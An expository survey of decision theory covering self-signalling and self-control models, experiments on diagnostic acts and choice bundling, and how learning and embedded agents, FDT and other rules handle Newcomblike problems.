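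This result depends on memory, because a weak-willed Nina would always give up on Saturday if she had less than an even chance of remembering a lapse. It also depends on her being free to choose. If someone forced her to hold out on Saturday, her probability would stay at 0.2 and she wouldn't try on Sunday, whereas if left alone she tries 30% of the time. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that strict parents or rigid social norms can stop people from building up trust in themselves. They also show that people who fear looking weak to themselves can develop compulsive rules, which they follow even when giving in would do no harm. This is more likely when people have little confidence in their will and find it hard to check their own excuses.

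Nothing here conflicts with CDT. Nina's act on Saturday causes her memory of it on Sunday, which affects what she then believes and does. On Sunday she treats Saturday's act as evidence, as causal agents do with any past act. However, the model requires her to forget her motives, and Bénabou and Tirole cite research in which people recalled pain and cravings poorly.

### Self-signalling

In a model that Ronit Bodner and Dražen Prelec developed in the 1990s, an act can be worth performing for what it reveals, even if it changes nothing later. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, apply it to temptation. A person has some disposition θ, such as generosity or a weakness for drink, which influences their choices but which they can't observe by introspection. Demski's robots were in a similar position. The total utility of an act x is:

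u(x, θ) + λ × Σ_t h(t) × [P(t | x) − P(t)]

The first term is the ordinary utility of the outcome for someone with disposition θ. In the second, t ranges over the dispositions the person might have, h(t) is how pleased they would be to learn that they had disposition t, and P(t | x) is the probability they assign to having t after seeing themselves do x. The sum over t is the act's "diagnostic utility", and λ is its weight.

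In equilibrium, people choose the act with the highest total utility, given their disposition and how they will interpret the act, and they interpret an act as a sign only of dispositions that would lead someone to choose it. This assumes that people know they act partly to get good news about themselves. In a "face-value" version, they don't know this, and they interpret each act as if they had chosen it for its ordinary utility alone.

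In Prelec and Bodner's example, a man called Tom has the chance of a casual sexual encounter. His temptation is the sum of a lasting inclination and the chemistry of the occasion, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose giving in is worth his temptation minus 2/3 for its drawbacks. If he didn't care what his choice revealed, he would give in whenever his temptation was above 2/3, which happens 78% of the time.

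But Tom doesn't want to have a strong inclination to give in. Suppose he loses 1 unit of utility for each unit of inclination he believes he has. In equilibrium, he now gives in only when temptation is above 1, which happens half the time. With that threshold, his estimate of his inclination is 2/3 after giving in and 1/3 after abstaining, so giving in loses him an extra 1/3 of a unit. Adding this to the 2/3 he already loses by giving in yields the threshold of 1.

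Harry doesn't mind his inclination but dislikes the thought of giving in often in the future. When the threshold is 1, a person's inclination equals the share of occasions on which they give in, so someone with inclination 0.4 gives in 40% of the time. With the same figures, Harry therefore expects to give in on two thirds of later occasions if he gives in now and on one third if he abstains, and his threshold is also 1. But he knows that abstaining won't change his inclination or make later encounters rarer.

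Under CDT, whether Harry's expectation gives him a reason to abstain depends on what he cares about. If he cares only about the later encounters, today's choice doesn't affect them, and he should give in whenever temptation is above 2/3. If expecting them distresses him, giving in now would cause that distress, which counts like any other pain. A pill that stopped Harry from drawing conclusions about himself would remove his reason to abstain if he cared only about his distress. An evidential agent who cared about the encounters would still have the same reason to abstain after taking the pill.

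Tom still abstains to avoid the worse news about himself, even when he knows that this is his motive. His estimate averages 1/2 however the occasion turns out, so he can't improve his self-image on average. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where failing to wash proves that the hands are dirty, though washing doesn't prove that they are clean. In the face-value version, Tom's threshold is about 1.02 and his estimate averages 0.39, so he ends up thinking too well of himself.

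Prelec and Bodner don't regard this as a full theory of self-control. The model doesn't include effort or inner conflict, and the wish for good news can itself be the temptation. For example, a man may put off joining a dating service because joining would mean admitting that he couldn't find a partner in the usual way.

### Do people act for good news about themselves?

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky 1984) reports the best-known experiment. Thirty-eight undergraduates kept a forearm in cold water until they couldn't bear it, then exercised and repeated the test. Between the tests, they were told that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold in a way that reveals an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Half were told that people with the condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and half that they tolerate it less well. Most students' tolerance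 shifted in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, and most were not aware of having tried to change it. A sizeable minority admitted trying, and they were pessimistic about their hearts.

Enduring cold water can't improve an inborn heart condition, so the students seem to have endured it because doing so would be good news about their hearts. But like Harry, they may have wanted reassurance, which a causal agent could want too. The sample was also small, and what the experimenters told the students may have changed how much the cold hurt.

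Philosophers disagree about what such people believe. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, denies that self-deceivers do to themselves what a liar does to someone else. He thinks that in the experiment, a wish for a long life led the students to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that whatever produced the shift must have registered both the students' natural tolerance and the altered one, which is more than biased reasoning usually involves.

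They also tested self-signalling with 85 students at Princeton. Each student classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like". In a second round, they guessed the category of each character before seeing it and then classified it again. They earned $0.02 for each correct answer. In each group, three students also won $40 each, for the most accurate classifications in one group and the most accurate guesses in the other. Changing a classification to match a guess couldn't make the guess more accurate and would probably cost the student money.

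When the bonus was for classifying, students changed their first answer to agree with their guess on 18.3% of trials and changed it to disagree on 11.7%. When it was for guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. A guess might influence what people see even if they have no stake in it, but that wouldn't explain why the gap more than doubled when the bonus depended on guessing well.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, found a limit to the effect in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. People drew flattering conclusions from their own acts only when the feedback was vague. Sloman and colleagues explain this by the difference between intervening and observing. Someone who deliberately changes a test result shouldn't treat it as evidence of the trait being tested, but vagueness lets them see their act as something they merely observed.

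### What happens when people link their choices?

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested Ainslie's idea more directly in 2001, as Bénabou and Tirole report. For each participant, they first found two sums of money that produced a reversal of preference. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both payments were delayed by ten more days. Participants then faced the immediate choice again, knowing that it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals.

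| Condition | Share who switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| Free to choose differently each time | 33% |
| Also free, but told that today's choice best indicates the later ones | 46% |
| One choice settles all five | 84% |

The 33% was statistically significant, but the difference between the first two conditions was not. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that people wait because they see today's choice as a sign of later ones. Some of those who switched may have been inconsistent, since the experimenters had picked sums for which each person's preference was unstable. The third condition doesn't test self-prediction, because one choice there causes the whole series, and CDT would recommend valuing it as a series.

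A later experiment by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues used the same three conditions with smokers. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports that in both experiments people discounted the future less when the experimenters suggested the link, and less still when they imposed it. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review reduced discounting.

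The early results also had a rival explanation. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and a series of rewards adds up to more money than a single one. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, therefore kept the totals the same. They asked 252 adults online to choose between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, in one, three or nine instalments. People were willing to wait longer when the money came in more instalments. The effect was close in size to what adding up hyperbolic values predicts, though the tests couldn't establish that the two were equivalent.

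Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, ran a similar experiment with 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. One group chose between sooner and later gains, and the other between sooner and later losses. The later option totaled $900. Bundles of three or nine increased the weight smokers gave to the later option, and the effect was larger for losses. This might be useful to people who advise smokers, since continuing to smoke brings a series of health losses.

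In both experiments the money was hypothetical, and a single choice settled the whole series. The results support Ainslie's arithmetic but don't show whether people tie free choices together by predicting their own behaviour, and neither experiment measured whether anyone smoked less. Hofmeyr (2015), in *The Economics of Addiction*, criticises research on smokers for relying on hypothetical rewards and for assuming that discounting is hyperbolic. His own analysis confirmed that smokers tend to discount the future more than non-smokers, but cast doubt on whether a hyperbolic curve best describes choices over time. If some people discount at a constant rate, bundling shouldn't change their choices for the reason Ainslie gives.

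Thinking of a choice as one of a series can also weaken restraint. Someone who sees today's breakfast as the first of several may choose the tasty, unhealthy option because they expect to choose the healthy one tomorrow. Ainslie's account works only for people who expect tomorrow's choice to be like today's.

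## What do agents settle on when they learn from repeated choices?

An agent that faces the same problem many times can learn the payoff of each act and how it tends to choose. This might stop a causal agent from repeatedly losing to the same predictor.

Suppose a player can name zero, name one, or leave. If it names the number a predictor expected, it loses 1 and plays another round. If it names a number and the predictor was wrong, it gains 3 and the game ends. If it leaves, it gets 0. The predictor is practically never wrong.

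Whatever the player believes about the forecast, at least one of the numbers has at least a 50% chance of differing from it. Naming that number has a U of at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the player names it and loses. The calculation is the same after a thousand losses. By then the player may well have learned that the predictor is always right, but U doesn't depend on this correlation between forecasts and choices. The game is a repeated version of the Adversarial Offer.

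This calculation covers only one round, but a sophisticated player also counts its later losses. If it will leave with probability q in each later round, it expects to lose (1 − q) ÷ q in those rounds. When it thinks both forecasts are equally likely, the U of playing now is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − q) ÷ q, which is zero at q = 1/3. In equilibrium, it can therefore leave with probability 1/3 in each round and lose 2 on average, which is better than losing forever but worse than leaving at once and losing nothing.

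Some defenders of CDT reply that an agent can avoid this problem by insisting on ratifiable choices. Such an agent would stay undecided, as in the Adversarial Offer, and this helps only if the predictor can't foresee what the agent will eventually choose. In that case, the agent wins half the rounds and gains 2 on average.

### Learners that put a value on acts

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies simpler agents that learn by trial and error in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its acts. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, the car may get better results on the careful days. But once drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

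"Value-based" agents keep a running estimate of how much reward each act brings, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its randomising will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability c, taking one box gives an average reward of 10c and taking both gives 10c + 5. Taking both looks better by 5 at every value of c, so the agent drifts towards always taking both and ends up with 5, even though always taking one box would have given it 10.

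This agent compares the two acts as causal decision theory prescribes, even though it has no concept of causation. This is because its estimates for both acts come from periods when it had much the same policy, so the predictor treated both acts alike.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every act the agent still takes has the highest expected reward given the policy. The proof assumes that the agent eventually almost always picks the act with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent keeps trying every act, and it adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that stops experimenting may settle on taking one box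 because it no longer checks what reward it would get from taking both.

The result also depends on what the predictor can see. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, however the agent randomises, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. The agent's averages then approach V, and the agent learns to take one box. The same learning rule can therefore lead to either theory's recommendation, so I doubt that experience alone could settle the dispute between them.

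### When learning never settles

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value never follows that policy. It favours Aleppo until its estimate for Aleppo drops, then favours Damascus, and so on. Even if it favours each city for half its life, it does badly, because Death knows which city it currently favours and is nearly always there.

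A "softmax" agent does better. It picks each act with a probability that rises with the act's estimated value, and its choices become less random over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. The agent reliably learned this policy if its randomness faded slowly enough.

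Softmax agents can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, and prove that a softmax agent almost surely never converges in it. When the agent is near the ratifiable policy, what it learns moves it further away. They suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth -10 and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. In their simulations, an agent that nearly always took the act with the highest estimate moved in ever longer cycles.

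When Mary misses her equilibrium because she deliberates with too little caution, she can reach it by taking smaller steps, but smaller steps don't prevent these failures in the three-act problem.

### Learners that put a value on policies

One remedy is to learn how much reward each whole policy yields. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that did this settled on the policy with the highest evidential utility among those they considered.

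Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, study the problem with a different kind of learner. When it has no basis for assigning probabilities to some hypotheses, it keeps them as a set and judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst of them. When it updates on an observation that rules out some course of events, it also records what its policy would have earned if those events had happened, so that a plan that looked best in advance still looks best later.

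In Newcomb's problem this agent found the optimal policy of taking one box. Learners that average the rewards of whole policies can find it too, so the agent's caution probably doesn't explain its success. So far Aryal and colleagues have built the agent only for problems with a single recurring situation and finitely many outcomes.

### Predicting oneself without contradiction

An agent that models the world it lives in needs to predict itself, because it is part of that world, while a learner that only keeps averages does not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own program, it should already know what it will do. Self-prediction can also lead to paradox. If a program predicts whether it will output 0 or 1 and then outputs the opposite, no definite prediction can be right.

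In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid the paradox by letting some answers be random. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about any program, including themselves. Asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, it answers yes if the probability is higher, no if it is lower, and either way if it is exactly p. When the contrary program asks about itself with p set to one half, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are permitted. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

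They then use it to build a causal agent. The agent models what would happen if something replaced its output with 0 or with 1, and it measures utility on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes a coin that lands on 1 with probability:

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) ÷ 2

If act 1 has a U of 0.6 and act 0 has a U of 0.8, this probability is 0.4. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 0.5, and performs act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. Here the answer is no, so the agent performs act 0, which has the higher U. If both acts have the same U, the probability is 0.5 and the oracle answers at random, so the agent's choice is random too.

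Several such agents can model one another without endlessly simulating each other's simulations. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play a Nash equilibrium when the oracle answers their questions consistently. In a game where one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they don't, each shows heads half the time. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, so they avoid Ann and Bob's failure to coordinate.

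The oracle gives an independent answer each time it is consulted. Death could use it to learn the traveller's probability of going to each city, but not which city the traveller's own question would lead to. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the predictors that cause CDT the most trouble, which can foresee which option an undecided agent will end up choosing.

### Which equilibrium do Bayesian learners reach?

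The agents in that theorem already have correct models of one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn how the others play. They proved that players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if they update by Bayes's rule and always choose the best response to their beliefs. Each player's beliefs must also give some positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

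That condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might use and beliefs about how likely each one is. The first player's best response to their beliefs may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and so their best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves this with reflective oracles. It uses a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't compute how close each approximation is.

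They apply the same class to an agent that predicts its own later acts from its past acts, then picks the best present act given that prediction. This is sophisticated choice with a learned forecast. An agent with Ben's history of smoking would at first expect to smoke tomorrow and revise the forecast as its choices improved. Wyeth and colleagues show that the agent can consistently include its own actual policy among the possibilities it considers. An earlier result is that, under further assumptions, such an agent comes to choose as well as one that plans its whole future.

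This agent keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own acts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) drop that separation. Their agents assign probabilities to whole "universes", each of which specifies how both the agent and everything else behave. An act can then be evidence about other agents. The researchers chose the version of EDT that conditions on the next act, partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together.

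The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent, neither of which knows that the other is a copy. In each round, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. At the start, each assigns probability α to the other being a copy. If the other is not a copy, the agent thinks the other's policy is drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

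With these payoffs, V is higher for cooperating exactly when the agent is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy. Let m be the share of policies in the pool (weighted by probability) that would defect in every round so far against a defector. After those rounds of mutual defection, its confidence is:

α ÷ (α + (1 − α) × m)

Suppose α is 0.1, so both agents start by defecting. If only a tenth of the pool would have defected in all of the first four rounds, each agent's confidence that it faces a copy is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%, after those rounds, and both agents cooperate from then on. But if α is 0.01 and at least 5% of the pool would always defect, confidence never rises above about 17%, and the two copies defect forever. A causal agent would defect in every round even if it were certain that it faced a copy.

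Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others', and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on what it would mean if one of them acted unexpectedly. In the table, "linked" beliefs allow an agent's own policy to be evidence about the others. The results in every row assume a grain of truth, and those with linked beliefs also assume that the agent gives every possible history nonzero probability.

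| Beliefs about self and others | Setting | Play comes close to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Known repeated game, all moves visible | Nash equilibrium |
| Separate | Unknown game, with agents that act on hypotheses drawn at random from their beliefs | Nash equilibrium |
| Linked | Known repeated game, all moves visible | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Linked | The same, and all agents start with the same beliefs | Embedded equilibrium |
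| Linked | Unknown rewards, moves partly hidden | Subjective embedded equilibrium in which private histories can correlate the agents' acts |

None of these results guarantees a good outcome. An agent that doesn't know the rewards may wrongly believe that any departure from its usual policy would be disastrous. It then never tries anything else, so it never learns that the belief is false.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

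Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, goes further and treats acts as a kind of belief. For example, a robot's motor might turn on when the robot is confident that it will, and stay off when the robot is confident that it won't. The robot only has to settle on one of these two beliefs, and whichever it picks will be true, so it doesn't need a separate list of acts.

Let b(p) be the probabilities that would be correct if the agent's own probabilities were p. FixDT allows only fixed points, where b(p) = p, so that the agent's beliefs are correct when the agent holds them. If b is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. If there are several, FixDT selects the one with the highest expected utility.

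This resembles Arntzenius's rule of choosing the best equilibrium, except that a fixed point only has to be accurate, and the act it leads to needn't be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem with a practically perfect predictor, the beliefs "I will take one box and the million is there" and "I will take both and it isn't" can each be self-fulfilling, and FixDT would then select the first.

Some self-fulfilling predictions are hard to learn from experience. Suppose that when the robot's probability for the motor turning on is p, the motor turns on with probability 3p² − 2p³. The robot's prediction is then correct at the fixed points 0, 0.5 and 1. If it predicts 0.6, the motor turns on about 65% of the time, so the robot raises its prediction and eventually ends up near 1. It can learn to turn the motor on or off, but experience drives it away from 0.5. If the wiring were reversed, so that a prediction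 of 0.65 led to a frequency of about 0.6, the robot would move toward 0.5 and couldn't learn to keep the motor reliably on.

A false theory can also keep the robot from finding a good fixed point. If the robot becomes convinced that its beliefs always move towards a bad fixed point, it will settle there. The false theory and the true one make the same prediction there, so nothing the robot observes will correct its mistake.

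The short essay *On decision-prediction fixed points* applies a similar idea to people. Someone who believes they can improve may work at it and succeed, while someone who doubts it may not try. Since either belief can come true, the essay advises picking the more productive one. It also argues that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself, and that good enough self-prediction would remove it. One reader objects, I think correctly, that a person can accurately predict that they will stay in bed and still stay there. If Ben's craving will make him smoke tomorrow whatever he believes today, "I will abstain" isn't a fixed point, and he can't make it true by choosing to believe it.

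## What do other decision theories recommend?

CDT's advice to Mary depends on how likely she thinks she is to shoot Alfred. Some philosophers would still compare acts by their effects, but would change how the agent's beliefs about its own choice enter the comparison. Others think an agent should choose a policy or a way of deciding, which would settle both the present choice and later ones like it.

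### Comparing margins

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news an act can bring. Taking one box brings good news about what the predictor has already provided, and Gallow agrees with other causal theorists that the agent should ignore it. But an act can also bring news about how much good it does compared with the alternative. If Mary shoots, that is a sign that shooting does harm. She knows this before she decides, so Gallow thinks she should take it into account from the start.

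His rule for two acts compares their margins. An act's margin is the amount by which its U exceeds the other act's U for an agent who is sure of performing it. If U_A is causal utility as calculated by an agent sure of doing A, then:

margin of A over B = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

The agent should choose the act with the larger margin, where an act's margin is its value minus the alternative's value when she is sure she will choose it. Not shooting is worth 0 to Mary in either case. If she is sure she will shoot, shooting is worth −14, so its margin is −14. If she is sure she won't, shooting would be worth 6, so not shooting has a margin of −6. Since −6 is larger than −14, she should not shoot, however likely she thinks she is to do it, which is the verdict Egan wanted.

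| Problem | Margins | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoking 10, abstaining −10 | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes 1,000, one box −1,000 | Take both |
| Murder Lesion | Shooting −14, not shooting −6 | Don't shoot |
| Death in Damascus, with friends in Aleppo | Staying −900, leaving −1,100 | Stay |
| Nice demon | Act 1 1, Act 2 2 | Act 2 |
| Ben, with harms of 0, 5 and 7 and choices linked by temperament | Smoking 0.7, abstaining 1.7 | Abstain |

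With two acts, Gallow's rule gives the same advice as CDT gives to an agent who thinks it equally likely to perform either. But an agent who follows CDT and starts every problem with equal probabilities won't always get the same advice as the rule gives. Suppose a fairy godmother has left a cake in Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted a traveller would visit. She is right 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo and 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus. If the traveller gives each city the same probability, CDT recommends Damascus. If five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and only one to Damascus, and the traveller gives each road the same probability, then the probability of going to Aleppo is 5/6 and CDT recommends Aleppo. Gallow's rule recommends Damascus however many roads there are.

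Gallow explains in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* that David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski use the same rule for choices between two acts. Barnett calls his theory "graded ratifiability". An act is ratifiable if its margin is at least zero, and the rule makes ratifiability a matter of degree.

Barnett and Gallow disagree about problems with more than two acts. In one of Gallow's examples, a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $150 in box P if it expected the agent to take Q, $100 in Q if it expected R, and $50 in R if it expected P. In pairwise comparisons, P's margin is 115 larger than Q's, Q's is 80 larger than R's, and R's is 15 larger than P's. Barnett accepts that the agent's preferences then form a circle. Gallow considers such preferences irrational. Using a method adapted from a system for counting votes, he has the agent adopt the strongest preferences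 first and drop any that would complete a circle. The preference for R over P is the weakest and would complete the circle, so the agent drops it and takes P.

Gallow's theory sometimes recommends an act that is certain to pay less than another. Suppose a predictor always foresees which of two boxes an agent will point to with its left hand, and has put $100 in the other box. The agent can instead pay a small fee to point with its right hand, and the predictor can foresee right-handed choices no better than chance. Gallow recommends paying the fee, although pointing to the same box with the left hand would win the same amount without the fee, whatever the predictor did. He replies that an agent who used its left hand would be certain that it should have pointed to the other box. People who would pay for the unpredictable coin in Death in Damascus will probably agree with him.

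However, the rule doesn't help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Buying a box has a margin of −$0.25 over buying nothing, and buying nothing has a margin of −$1.25 or less over buying a box. So he still buys, and on Monday he would still pay $0.20 to avoid the sale.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option it knows to be the best. A player who firmly intends to choose Act 1 can know that the nice demon predicted this, and therefore that Act 1 yields 1 and Act 2 yields nothing, but graded ratifiability still requires Act 2.

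Gallow replies that CDT violates the platitude too, if someone can know something without being certain of it. Suppose the demon's reward for Act 2 is 1,000, and a player who knows she will choose Act 1 is 99.9% confident that she will. Act 1 then has a U of 0.999 and Act 2 has a U of 1, so CDT requires Act 2. Similarly, it can be rational to buy insurance that you know you won't need. This is a good answer to the platitude, but if the player becomes slightly more confident that she will choose Act 1, CDT permits it while Gallow's rule still forbids it.

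### When the past settles the choice

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* starts from one of Ahmed's objections to CDT. In it, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything must choose whether to raise an arm. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws together rule out raising it.

| | Past and laws rule out raising | Past and laws don't rule it out |
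|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't affect the past or the laws, so U is $9 higher for raising the arm than for not raising it. But anyone who raises it is in the right-hand column and loses $1, while anyone who doesn't is in the left-hand column and gains $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent shouldn't raise it.

On Kment's view, an agent should hold fixed all the facts that its decision doesn't causally affect. It should also evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with those facts. Let D be the hypothesis that those facts already determine what the agent will do, and call an act "open" if it is compatible with them. The rule is then:

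value of A = P(D | A is open) × V(A, given D) + P(not D | A is open) × U(A, given not D)

An agent who is sure its choice is determined should follow evidential decision theory, and one who is sure it isn't should follow causal decision theory.

Kment doesn't claim to solve Egan's cases, but one can apply the rule to Mary. If she is sure that her choice is determined, shooting is worth −14 and she shouldn't shoot. If she is sure that it isn't, shooting is worth 6 − 20s, as under CDT, where s is her probability of shooting. Now suppose D has a probability of 0.5, independently of the lesion and of what she does. If D is true, shooting is open only if she is in fact going to shoot, so P(D | shooting is open) is s ÷ (1 + s). The value of shooting is then:

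(s × (−14) + 6 − 20s) ÷ (1 + s) = (6 − 34s) ÷ (1 + s)

Shooting is better when s is below about 0.18, compared with 0.3 under CDT. Her self-prediction therefore still matters unless she is sure that her choice is determined.

The rule's advice in Newcomb's problem also depends on whether the agent believes in determinism. An agent who is certain that its choice is determined should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. By the same reasoning, Susan should give up smoking if she becomes convinced of determinism, unless a craving screens off her choice from the lesion. That is hard to accept, because smoking is still harmless and she would still enjoy it.

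### One decision for every instance

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the output that would lead to the best results, counting everything that depends on the function. If two prisoners reason in exactly the same way, each should suppose that the other will reach the same conclusion, so both stay silent. An accurate predictor contains something like a copy of the agent's reasoning, so FDT also recommends taking one box.

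Unlike EDT, FDT recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares explain how this case differs from Newcomb's problem by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the predictor made its forecast, she would commit to taking one box, because that would make the million more likely to be there, but she wouldn't commit to abstaining from smoking, because that wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. They conclude that a prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that a lesion does not.

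FDT applies the same idea to repeated choices. An agent who follows it thinks of her decision function as being like an addition sum, which can't have one answer this week and another next week. If she will face the same situation again with the same information, she treats a single output as settling both choices. So if Ben follows FDT and can't tell which of the two days it is, he chooses for both at once and abstains, whereas under CDT he could be stuck always smoking.

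If Ben remembers the first day, the function has different inputs on the two days and can give different outputs. If only temperament links his choices, the link seems more like a lesion than a prediction, so FDT should agree with CDT. Nina's ten choices are harder to classify because she reasons in much the same way each time, but with a different date and different memories. If she chose once for the whole series, she would abstain, but FDT has no precise test for whether her choices are similar enough to count as one.

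FDT does well in the Adversarial Offer. If the seller predicts the buyer's choice by modelling his reasoning, the buyer should expect the seller to have foreseen any purchase. He therefore buys nothing on Tuesday and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

### Three theories on one graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows what the theories hold fixed by drawing each problem as variables joined by arrows. A "mechanised" graph adds a variable for whatever governs each ordinary one. For example, an arrow runs to the agent's act from its decision rule, which specifies what the agent would do given each possible observation.

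In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the act and to the predictor's way of forecasting, and another runs from the way of forecasting to the forecast. The act and the forecast together determine the payoff. In the formulas below, E is the expected value and "do" marks a variable that the agent supposes was set by an intervention.

| Theory | What it calculates | What stays fixed as the agent compares options |
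|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[payoff \| act, observations] | What the agent has observed |
| CDT | E[payoff \| do(act), observations] | Observations, and beliefs about everything the act doesn't cause, including the decision rule and the forecast |
| FDT | E[payoff \| do(decision rule)] | Beliefs about whatever doesn't depend on the decision rule, such as a lesion |

Under EDT, the act is evidence about the decision rule and so about the forecast. Under CDT, the agent intervenes on the act, which removes the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act is not evidence about the forecast. Under FDT, the agent intervenes on the decision rule itself, so the forecast changes along with the act.

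In the twin prisoners' case, a physical intervention on one prisoner's rule leaves the other's unchanged, so even an agent who chooses a whole rule will confess. FDT instead requires a "logical" graph, in which changing what a shared program does changes it in both prisoners at once. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how an agent could discover such logical links by observation and experiment, even in principle. They suggest that a version of EDT that conditions on the decision rule would probably be an adequate substitute.

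### Acting as if bound in advance

FDT's formula leaves out what the agent has observed, a feature called updatelessness. This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a case where EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there, and it is right 99% of the time. EDT and CDT agents then average $11,000, while an agent who takes only the million when it is there, and the thousand when it is not, averages $990,010.

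EDT and CDT agents would therefore both bind themselves to take one box if they had the chance before the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can do just as well without binding itself, by acting as it would have wanted to commit to acting. To do this, it has to choose a decision rule and also stop conditioning on what it sees. S. A. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of CDT of this kind, which keeps the ordinary concept of causation. (This is not the Barnett who proposed graded ratifiability.)

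A resolute agent doesn't need an outside constraint either, but it must have adopted a plan. If it first hears about Newcomb's problem after the forecast and evaluates plans causally, it will plan to take both boxes and will do so. An updateless agent takes one box even if it never thought about the problem beforehand, because it follows the policy it would have chosen then. A single policy covers every occasion on which the agent has the same information, so it also settles later choices of that kind.

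Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss what agents can lose if they are unable to bind themselves. In their best-known example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve wants to eat as much of it as she can, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many slices. One more slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think her problem is a lack of self-control, not irrationality. A policy covering all the slices could keep her in Eden, but no such policy is best, because she could always have taken one more.

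### Schwarz's objections to FDT

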